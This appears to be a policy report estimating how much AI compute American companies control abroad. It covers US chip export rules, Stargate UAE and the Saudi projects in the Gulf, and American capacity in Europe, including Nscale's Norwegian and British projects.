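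The 7% ceiling was much tighter. At the density Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi, 350,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 170 megawatts. The Emirates were not among the 18 partners, so an American company that wanted to own a one-gigawatt site there at that density would have needed about 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay under 7%. The whole world had fewer than that at the end of 2025. Of the four countries that would overtake the United States in Carnegie's ranking after a one-year delay, Finland and Canada were partners, while the Emirates and India were not.

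Buyers outside the partner countries faced stricter limits. The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The general license quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. A country could double this quota by giving the US government security assurances, and companies could apply for separate quotas to build specific national data centers.

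The rule also set a separate limit for training. Without special permission, an approved company could not use more than 10^26 operations to train a closed model (one whose weights it keeps private) outside the United States and the partner countries. This limit is a hundred times the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Approved companies also had to meet strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and notify the government 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

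In *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), the law firm Wiley Rein expected the largest American cloud companies to be the main early recipients of universal approval. It also noted considerable opposition from American industry and allied governments. Most requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so the ceilings never limited anyone.

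### The November 2026 rule

The rule formally remained in place for another year and a half, until the Commerce Department rescinded it on November 19, 2026, as part of a new rule. The main aim of the new rule, according to its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from using American chips in foreign data centers. It does not cap how much of its compute an American company may place abroad.

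Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent many chips it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in those countries. This is about 760 H100s, which need only one or two megawatts. Data centers that already exceed this threshold have 90 days to get a license.

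According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the computing power of data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't get around this limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites. The rule also covers sites that start serving Chinese customers after receiving their chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media.

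Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers more likely than most to pass chips on to others. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the list. The Bureau reviews each application individually, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), so buyers in these countries may still get chips. In response, Singapore's government said it was looking for ways to give legitimate businesses there "trusted access" to advanced chips.

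The second requirement doesn't apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or for their foreign subsidiaries, as long as someone files reports on them. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get its chips without a license but needs one if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

### How the exemption favors American companies

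The exemption can raise the American-controlled share of compute in the five countries even if the total grows more slowly or new deliveries fall. Suppose a country receives 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, half for American companies and half for others. After the rule, licensing problems cut deliveries to the others to 20,000. Some of their customers rent from American cloud companies instead, and those companies increase their purchases to 60,000. Total deliveries fall to 80,000, but the American share of them rises from 50% to 75%.

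In this example, American companies have only 10,000 more H100-equivalents abroad than they would have had without the rule. If they had kept buying 50,000, their percentage of deliveries would still have risen to 71%, but the rule would have added nothing to American-controlled compute abroad. A rise in the percentage of compute in Malaysia or Brazil that American companies control is therefore weak evidence that the offshore share is rising. The offshore share could fall slightly if American companies bought the 30,000 H100-equivalents that the other buyers couldn't get and used them at home.

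Companies may also change who owns the chips to avoid the license requirement. A Malaysian developer that planned to buy chips and rent them to an American cloud company could instead rent it only the building and let it buy the chips. The chips would be in the same place but would count as American under the ownership test. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users," so the developer might be able to keep ownership of the chips if the Bureau accepts the cloud company as the end user.

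American companies that rent chips to Chinese customers will be worse off. When an American company owns a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and rents it to a Chinese company, the chip already counts as American under the ownership test. If an American AI developer then replaces the Chinese customer, the chip will also count as American under the use test, even though it stays in Johor.

The exemption may change. The rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and the government could narrow the exemption if it found that American buyers were letting chips reach China.

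### What the reports could reveal

According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, or whoever later transfers the chips, has to file the reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that they are due monthly. If each report names the buyer, the type and number of chips, and the delivery address, the US government will have a record that public sources lack, showing both the owner and the country for American companies' chips. Officials could then add up new American-owned compute in five countries without inferring it from trade values and company accounts.

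Such a record wouldn't include chips that arrived before November 2026, and it wouldn't cover Europe, the Gulf, Japan or India. A delivery report also doesn't show whether a chip is running or who rents it. The public may never see the figures, because US law generally keeps export filings confidential.

The Diffusion Rule would have produced better data for this purpose. Approved companies would have had to account for their chips twice a year, site by site. They would also have had to calculate the share of their total compute that was abroad, to show that it was under the 50% ceiling. When the government dropped the ceilings, it also gave up the easiest way to find out how close companies were to them.

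### The argument over building abroad

Those who want American companies to build more abroad mainly cite competition with China. Egan writes that the country that provides the most compute worldwide will have great influence over the rules for using it, and that American data centers can crowd out Chinese ones. If partner governments can't get American chips, or fear that Washington will cut them off, they may help create a market for Chinese chips. A Chinese state fund is investing close to $100 billion in the country's semiconductor industry.

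The threat of Chinese exports is probably not immediate. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's compute, not counting smuggled chips, so China has little to spare. American companies can also gain market share abroad without exporting chips, because foreign customers can use American models that run in the United States. Egan is concerned about the longer term, when China may have its own complete supply chain. Partners might also object to depending entirely on machines in another country, especially since the Diffusion Rule showed that the United States was prepared to limit their access.

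Egan proposes making Australia and Britain trusted partners in developing the most advanced AI, so that American companies can build there when they can't get power in the United States. This would make commercial sense only if delays in the United States were fairly serious, because a one-year delay wouldn't put either country ahead of the United States in Carnegie's ranking.

American policy has been inconsistent about which countries to favor. In July 2025, Egan named Brazil as a priority for closer partnership, to draw it toward the United States. Sixteen months later, the Commerce Department put Brazil on its list of countries that need licenses. American cloud companies can still build there freely, but Brazilian companies that want their own chips must wait for Washington's approval. The license requirement may protect the chips, but it is unlikely to convince Brazilians that the United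 States is a reliable supplier.

The main argument against building abroad is security. Each new site is another place where someone could steal model weights or divert chips, as smugglers supplying China already do. Egan accepts the risk but thinks safeguards can manage it. Egan would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while allowing other partners enough compute for less advanced work.

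That may be a sensible way to protect a technological lead, but it offers little protection if states agree to a strict compute cap. Even the hypothetical 100-megawatt site in Lisbon could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under two and a half hours at full speed.

Critics also worry that the United States loses leverage once the chips are on foreign soil, because the host government controls the site and the power supply. The usual reply is that the host will keep needing new chips. At the recent growth rate, the world's stock of compute doubles in about nine months, so a country that stopped receiving chips would lose half its share of the total in that time. In the November rule, the United States relies on this kind of pressure, threatening new license requirements and import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. But the pressure takes months to have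 much effect, and in a dispute over a training run that lasts days or weeks, the host could cut the power long before it missed the next delivery of chips.

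## The Gulf: Stargate UAE and the Saudi projects

The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, is the largest AI data center project outside the United States. President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled it in May 2025. A week later, OpenAI and five partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will be the first part of the campus. At the density projected for that cluster, the whole campus would hold about 10 million H100-equivalents, probably twice as many as American companies own abroad today. Two buildings with room for 200 megawatts are complete. Saudi Arabia also has large plans, but fewer details are public.

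### Who owns and runs Stargate UAE

According to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, G42 is paying for the buildings. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is developing them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The partners didn't name the landowner at the launch, but it is presumably G42 or an Emirati public body. EWEC, Abu Dhabi's utility, procures the emirate's electricity.

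Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the cluster, according to the official launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). Of the other American partners, Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco supplies network equipment. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

It is less clear who will own the chips. Epoch AI names G42 as the likely owner, and in November 2025 the US government authorized G42 to buy Nvidia chips. But earlier that autumn, the first licenses under the US–UAE agreement covered only chips that American companies would operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Epoch AI infers from reported export agreements that "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year. If Oracle buys some of them, one building could hold both Emirati-owned and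 American-owned chips.

G42 (2025) described the cluster as "being built by G42 for OpenAI," which suggests that OpenAI will have the right to use it. It is not clear how long that right lasts or whether it covers all of the capacity. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 would use its chips to process data for hyperscalers, AI agent developers, and customers in energy and health care. OpenAI may therefore share the site with others.

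| Part of the project | Who has it | American? |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Presumably G42 or an Emirati public body | No |
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | No |
| Power supply | EWEC | No |
| Chips | Probably G42, possibly Oracle in part | Probably not |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Yes |
| Use | OpenAI, perhaps with other customers | Mostly |

Stargate UAE therefore adds little or nothing to the offshore share under the ownership test, but all of it counts under the operation test and most or all of it under the use test. This holds even though many of the people it serves will be Emiratis, because a ministry that sends questions to an OpenAI model doesn't control the chips the model runs on.

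The agreement also commits the Emirates to invest in the United States. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the country would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own. Matching investment would slow the rise in the offshore share but not prevent it. If American companies controlled one new gigawatt in Abu Dhabi and one in Texas, half of the new capacity would be abroad, compared with about 15% of their current capacity. Keeping the share at 15% would take almost 6 new gigawatts at home for each one in Abu Dhabi.

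### The first 200 megawatts

The partners didn't announce how many chips the first phase would hold. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts (Gulf Today, 2025). At that rate, 200 megawatts can power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates this at 253,000 H100-equivalents and the cost at $7.6 billion. That would add 5% to the 5 million H100-equivalents that American companies probably have abroad and raise the offshore share by less than one percentage point.

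G42's known license doesn't cover enough chips to fill the first phase, although Semafor reported that the company had secured the chips it needed. The license allows G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which would draw about 68 megawatts. That limit may refer to modules with two processors each, but even 70,000 processors would draw only about 136 megawatts. Unless Oracle brings its own chips or G42 has received further licenses, part of the first phase will be empty when it opens.

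The schedule has slipped by about three months, a small delay for a project this size in a country that came under missile attack during construction. At the launch in May 2025, the partners promised 200 megawatts in 2026. That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, narrowed the date to the third quarter, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026, the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

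Chips began to arrive before the buildings were ready. Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* quotes a statement from the Emirati embassy in Washington that the country had received its first batch of advanced chips and that more were on the way. The embassy dated the statement a year after Trump's visit, so the chips arrived by May 2026. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* links the shipment to G42 and Stargate UAE but doesn't give its size.

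*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026, that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. The first phase therefore counts as built capacity, but this doesn't establish that any chips are running. Technicians still have to install and connect the servers and test the cooling under load. Epoch AI's November 18 update still listed the site at zero megawatts, with the first phase due to start around December 1. But its most recent satellite image was a year old, so the zero is weak evidence that nothing is running. Until the partners or a new image confirm otherwise, the safest assumption is that the site adds no running compute.

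### What is already running

The Emirates had 475.8 megawatts of running data center capacity in 2026, across 26 sites and ten operators. The figure comes from a study for the Gulf Data Centre Association, summarized in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). It covers data centers of every kind, including those that store bank records and host websites. The first phase of Stargate UAE would add 42%. The full cluster would be twice the size of the country's 2026 capacity, and the campus more than ten times.

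Khazna runs 286 of those megawatts, or 60%. The other operators include at least one Chinese company, Alibaba, which opened its second data center in Dubai in October 2025.

Some of the UAE's AI compute is already American-controlled. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs a local service on chips in Emirati data centers, and that Abu Dhabi's government uses it in a pilot project to check permit applications for food imports. A G42 subsidiary has signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati businesses and schools. Neither the service nor the agreement depended on Stargate UAE being open.

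Microsoft is a clearer case because it will own its chips. Fortune (2025) reported that it has licenses to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the Emirates as part of a $15.2 billion investment. Microsoft gave that figure in equivalents of the A100, an older chip with about a third of the H100's speed, so the licenses cover about 19,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 89,000 for G42's 35,000 chips. If Microsoft uses GB300s, they will draw only about 15 megawatts.

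The Gulf's total data center capacity also limits how much American compute it can have. The six Gulf states run 1,055.5 megawatts of data centers. If all of it were AI compute as dense as SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, and American companies controlled every chip, the Gulf would have 1.24 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what American companies probably have abroad. The true figure must be far lower, since much of this capacity is used for ordinary computing or belongs to local companies. Most American-controlled compute abroad is therefore outside the Gulf.

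### The remaining 4.8 gigawatts

In October 2025, G42 expected to finish Stargate UAE's full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That looks like a target rather than a commitment, since a G42 spokesperson cited in Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* said that neither the remaining 800 megawatts nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion date.

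Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. The first two buildings took about a year and a half, from land clearing in June 2025 to completion in December 2026. Epoch AI calculated that if builders had started eight more 100-megawatt buildings together in December 2025 and worked at the same pace, the cluster could reach a gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. It then added several months because construction would probably be staggered. As of November 2025, satellite images showed no clear sign of work on any of the eight. If all eight started in December 2026 instead, they would be finished in mid-2028 at the same pace.

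The full Stargate UAE cluster would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 40% of what American companies probably have abroad now. But if the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, American companies will own about 100 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, and the cluster would add only about 2% to that.

The timetable in the Gulf Data Centre Association's study is much faster. After the first phase, the project would add 250 megawatts every quarter, more than half of the country's present data center capacity. Stargate UAE would reach a gigawatt in late 2027. Even at that rate, the campus would have only about 4.2 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and would not reach 5 until late 2031. Construction is currently far slower. The whole country has 416.5 megawatts under construction, about a twelfth of the planned campus, and that figure presumably includes the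 two buildings that G42 has just finished.

Chip supply could also slow the project. Under the 2025 agreement, all buyers in the Emirates together may import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. That is enough for roughly one gigawatt of GB300s, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute. Approvals have been much smaller, and G42's known license covers 7% of one year's maximum. Talal Al Kaissi, who represents G42 in talks with the US Commerce Department, told Semafor that the campus would need "a lot more."

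The other 4 gigawatts also need tenants. In October 2025, Al Kaissi said G42 was in "deep discussions" about them with other American hyperscalers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that Google, Microsoft and the chip designers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm were in advanced talks to join the campus. Both reports describe talks rather than signed leases, and the war began four months after Al Kaissi's statement.

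Much of this capacity would count as American if it were built. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) says the campus's compute is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers." That could include Emirati cloud companies that Washington approves, so 4 gigawatts is an upper limit on what American companies could control there.

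### Electricity

The whole campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The Emirates used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and 5 gigawatts running continuously for a year would use 43.8 TWh, or 25% of that.

That calculation leaves out cooling. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a company press release published by IT Business Net, assumes that each watt for chips needs another 0.18 watts for cooling and other equipment, a typical design figure for new sites in the Emirates. The table shows the result at full load.

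| Project | Power for chips | Power for the whole site | Electricity per year | Share of 2025 demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 200 MW | 236 MW | 2.1 TWh | 1.2% |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 1,180 MW | 10.3 TWh | 6.0% |
| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | 5,900 MW | 51.7 TWh | 29.9% |

Data centers don't run at full load all year. The country's data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025, an average of 340 megawatts, or 72% of the capacity they had in 2026. At a similar rate, the campus would use electricity equal to a little over a fifth of the country's 2025 demand.

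The press release argues that these plans don't fit the official outlook. It cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all the country's data centers will use just over 6 TWh in 2030, whereas Stargate UAE alone would use 7.2 TWh at 70% load. But the release also says the forecast assumed growth in the kind of space that banks, telephone companies and cloud providers already rent. Because the forecast left out the campus, it isn't evidence about whether the campus will be built. It does suggest that anyone who planned the grid around 6 TWh will have to add much more supply.

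Annual totals also don't show when power is hardest to supply. On an August night, air conditioners are running across the emirate and solar farms produce nothing, while a data center needs as much power as at noon. The campus is supposed to use nuclear, solar and gas power, so at night its electricity has to come from nuclear plants, gas plants or batteries.

In November 2026, investors completed the financing for Taweelah C, a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant in Abu Dhabi that will cost $2.1 billion, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). At full output, it could supply twice the power Stargate UAE needs, but the whole campus would need more than two such plants, and Taweelah C will have other customers. South Korea, a partner in the UAE's nuclear plant, has agreed to help build a power grid for the Stargate project.

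G42 has an advantage over American developers waiting for grid connections because the state plans the power supply and backs the project. Electricity prices are less of an attraction. Data centers in Abu Dhabi pay about $70 per megawatt-hour, according to the Gulf Data Centre Association's study, and those in Dubai pay $110. Electricity supply probably won't delay the first gigawatt. To power the full campus, the UAE would have to raise electricity production by a quarter or more while other demand also grows.

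### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Six months later, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

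The strikes showed that running capacity can fall, and a damaged data center may stay on a list of built sites long after its machines have stopped. The published figures don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers in the three buildings, so the loss of AI compute is unknown, though it was probably small compared with what American companies have worldwide.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. A map in the video, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight," marked the supposed location. Two sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted during the war.

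Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were revising the plan for the campus, citing six people familiar with the matter, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and building those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the redesign included air defenses, with interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

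G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned." It added that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience, which doesn't rule out the changes Reuters described. The completion of the first two buildings in December supports G42's account of the first phase but is not evidence either way about the other 4.8 gigawatts. The Gulf Data Centre Association's study also mentions that the Emirates are considering a network of sites, but it may be repeating Reuters.

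Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Underground halls and blast-resistant concrete take more time and money than the buildings G42 has built so far, and each new site would need its own grid connection. A company deciding where to put its next gigawatt also has to consider the risk of another war. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the region, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long advertised themselves as safe havens.

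Splitting the campus's 5 gigawatts across five sites would make the compute harder for an attacker to destroy, but also somewhat less useful for a single large training run. Developers can train across several sites, but they need a great deal of fiber between them and usually lose some speed. Companies can serve users from many separate sites almost as well as from one.

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi government backs Humain, the country's main AI company. In May 2025, American companies including Nvidia, AMD and Amazon announced deals with Humain and G42, and Nvidia agreed to ship Humain an initial 18,000 GB300 chips. The chips would draw about 35 megawatts.

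In November 2025 the US government gave Humain the same approval as G42, for chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. According to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements." Soliman urges the Commerce Department to publish those requirements and set a timeline for deliveries, because chips lose value while companies wait for permits. If fully used, Humain's license would provide about 89,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what SpaceXAI has in Memphis.

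Humain will presumably own the chips it buys, so they will count as American only if an American company operates or leases them. Its clearest American tenant is xAI, which is to use a 500-megawatt data center that the two companies announced in November 2025. Other projects appear to be mainly Saudi. For example, Humain and the developer DataVolt plan to build 100 megawatts of a 360-megawatt data center in Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026).

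Saudi Arabia had 485.9 megawatts of data centers under construction in 2026, slightly more than the Emirates, according to the Gulf Data Centre Association's study. It has at most about 580 megawatts in operation, which is the total for all five Gulf states other than the Emirates. These figures, like those for the Emirates, include ordinary data centers.

Its longer-term plans are much larger. The planned Saudi sites would hold 7.1 million H100-equivalents, and Humain's license covers just over 1% of that compute. The sites would need about 1.8 gigawatts at the compute per gigawatt that Epoch AI's cluster list uses for the Abu Dhabi campus, or about 3.5 gigawatts at Stargate UAE's lower ratio.

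### Announced, built and running capacity

The table below uses the broad definition of American-controlled compute, which includes compute that American companies operate or lease long-term. The American part of Stargate UAE would probably be zero under the ownership test alone. Announced capacity includes everything already built, except in the Saudi row, where it covers only the planned AI sites on Epoch AI's list. The row for other Emirati sites assumes the 416.5 megawatts under construction included the first phase of Stargate UAE. "Unknown" means public figures don't separate American companies' AI chips from other equipment.

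| Capacity in gigawatts | Announced | American part | Built | American part | Running | American part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1.0 | Up to 1.0 | 0.2 | Up to 0.2 | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Rest of the campus | 4.0 | Up to 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other data centers in the Emirates | 0.7 | Unknown | About 0.5 | Unknown | About 0.5 | Unknown |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.8 to 3.5 | At least 0.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Under 0.6 | Unknown |

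## American AI capacity in Europe

Europe, including Britain and Norway, has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, and American companies probably control a little over half of Europe's share. Much of what they control is in ordinary cloud data centers, where outsiders can't tell AI chips from other equipment. The best-known projects have gone badly. OpenAI never signed for its planned capacity in Norway and paused a project in England, and Microsoft withdrew from a site near London. The largest plans for the next few years are in France, and most of the companies behind them are not American.

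### The Europe 2031 site count

Europe 2031 has the most complete public figures. It lists all the existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts that its team could find in company press releases, trade publications, national and local newspapers, and datasets such as Epoch AI's cluster list. The sites add up to about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. Most of today's capacity is in the Nordic countries. By 2031, France would have 37% of the total, or about 7.7 gigawatts, while Norway and Germany would have 9% each.

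The 5% share and the 2 gigawatts don't quite match. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026, and 5% of that is 1.5 gigawatts. If world capacity doubled during the year, 2 gigawatts would be just over 3% of it. Either Europe's share has already fallen below 5%, or the list is missing some capacity.

AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) forecasts capacity on the assumption that most projects will go ahead, but warns that developers may never build some of the announced sites. The largest ten of the 101 projects on its list account for more than half of the planned capacity. If those ten slipped past 2031, Europe would have less than 10.5 gigawatts that year.

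New announcements can also change the total quickly. A May 2026 draft of Europe 2031 projected just over 17 gigawatts by 2031, with about 4 gigawatts (24%) in France. The version published in June projected almost 4 gigawatts more, nearly all of it in France, where the projection rose to 7.7 gigawatts. Some capacity may also be listed twice. AI World gives the example of the Volt AI Gigafactory, a planned Dutch site that could become one of the "gigafactories" that the European Union wants to fund.

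### AI chips in ordinary cloud data centers

The paper also warns that the list could be too short, because some plans are still secret and general-purpose data centers may contain AI chips, though probably not many. Omitting these chips matters more for the American part than for the total, because American cloud companies own many of the largest general-purpose data centers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve European customers from cloud regions, which are groups of data centers in one area, in countries including Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany and the Nordic countries. When these companies own the chips and run the buildings, the compute is American under both the ownership and operation tests. No public source appears to show how many AI chips these regions contain.

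Total data center capacity gives some idea of how many unlisted AI chips there could be. The country totals on a map in MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026) add up to about 10 gigawatts of live capacity. If unlisted AI chips used 5% of that, they would add 0.5 gigawatts, or a quarter of the Europe 2031 total. Naschert and Dlin (2025), writing for S&P Global, put capacity at 21.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including companies' own server rooms and cryptocurrency mining.

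AI accounted for about 20% of the world's data center load in 2025, according to Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026). Applying that percentage to 21.3 gigawatts would give Europe 4.3 gigawatts of AI capacity, more than twice the figure from the site count. This is probably too high, because Europe would then have about 14% of the world's AI capacity. The customs data put only 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China, which would leave about 4% for Canada, the Gulf, Japan, India and everywhere else.

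The count still looks low for American companies. They probably own about 12% of the world's compute outside the United States. If all of Europe has only 5%, they must own at least 7% in other regions, and the Gulf has very little of it. Asia, Canada and Latin America may have that much, but a simpler explanation is that American cloud regions in Europe contain a fair number of unlisted AI chips. Allowing 0.5 gigawatts for these chips seems reasonable, though the true figure could be as high as 1 gigawatt.

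### The American part

Europe 2031 sorts sites by country, so estimating the American share requires another source. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48% of data center projects outside the United States, by investment value. If the same share holds for the listed European sites, American companies control about 1 of the 2 gigawatts. Adding 0.5 gigawatts of unlisted chips in their cloud regions brings their total to about 1.5 of 2.5 gigawatts, or 60%.

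The 48% figure is a weak basis for this estimate because it covers ordinary data centers as well as AI sites, and planned projects as well as existing ones. The American part would be about 1 gigawatt if there are no unlisted chips and about 2 gigawatts if there is 1 gigawatt of them, so a range is more realistic than a single figure.

At the start of 2026, AI data centers worldwide averaged about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis has 1,175. At those densities, 1.5 gigawatts in Europe would hold between 1 million and 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That is a fifth to a little over a third of the nearly 5 million that American companies probably own abroad. The comparison is rough because the European figure includes some chips that American companies only rent.

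### OpenAI and Microsoft in Norway

Nscale, a London company that builds data centers and rents out Nvidia chips, is involved in all three troubled projects. The largest is at Narvik, in northern Norway. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a 230-megawatt site with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and room for another 290 megawatts. Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian investment company, were each expected to own half, and OpenAI would be a customer.

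OpenAI wanted roughly half of Stargate Norway's 230 megawatts but never signed a contract, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft, which already had a $6.2 billion agreement at the site, took the capacity instead. In April 2026 it agreed to rent 30,000 more chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft will start renting them in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, so this part of the project will miss its original target date.

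Narvik counts as half British and half Norwegian under the ownership test, British under the operation test, and American under the use test. The change of customer does not affect the American total, because OpenAI and Microsoft are both American.

### The British projects

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025. The plan was to install 8,000 chips in north-east England and perhaps expand to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If these were GB300s, they would need about 16 megawatts at first and 60 after any expansion.

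OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, the month Microsoft took over its place in Narvik, Norway. OpenAI said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright. But OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a public listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. Narvik has cheap hydropower and OpenAI didn't sign there either, so British electricity prices are probably not the whole explanation.

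The third project is in Loughton, just outside London, where Nscale and Microsoft planned what they called the UK's largest AI supercomputer. It was to have 23,040 GB300 chips drawing about 45 megawatts, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). The site was due to open in 2027. In October 2026, the Telegraph reported that Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had announced, had withdrawn.

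Nscale had learned that Loughton would not get enough power until the 2030s. Some reports give this as Microsoft's reason for withdrawing from the data center planned there, but Microsoft declined to comment, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). A delay of several years would be reason enough, since the chips would be badly out of date when the site opened. MUFG describes similar waits for power in Europe's main data center cities (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) and says they are pushing developers to the Nordic countries and southern Europe.

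Together, Loughton and Stargate UK would have needed between 60 and 105 megawatts, or 3 to 5% of the AI capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for the end of 2026. Their setbacks show that announcements can be unreliable, but have little effect on the total amount of American compute in Europe.

They are also weak evidence that American companies are moving compute back home. In November 2026, Microsoft turned down an option worth tens of billions of dollars to more than double its contract at an Nscale site in Texas, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). Nscale plans to install 104,000 chips for Microsoft in Texas, so the option probably covered several times as many chips as Loughton would have had.

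### Nscale's contracts

*Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale had $103.4 billion of customer contracts by the end of August 2026. Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion, or 85%. American companies can therefore control a good deal of compute in Europe without owning data centers or chips there, although Nscale's contracts also cover sites in the United States.

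Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Its agreements with Anthropic are worth up to $44.6 billion, but nobody has committed to financing them. If Nscale can't raise the money, Anthropic will have to find replacement compute, which could be in any country.

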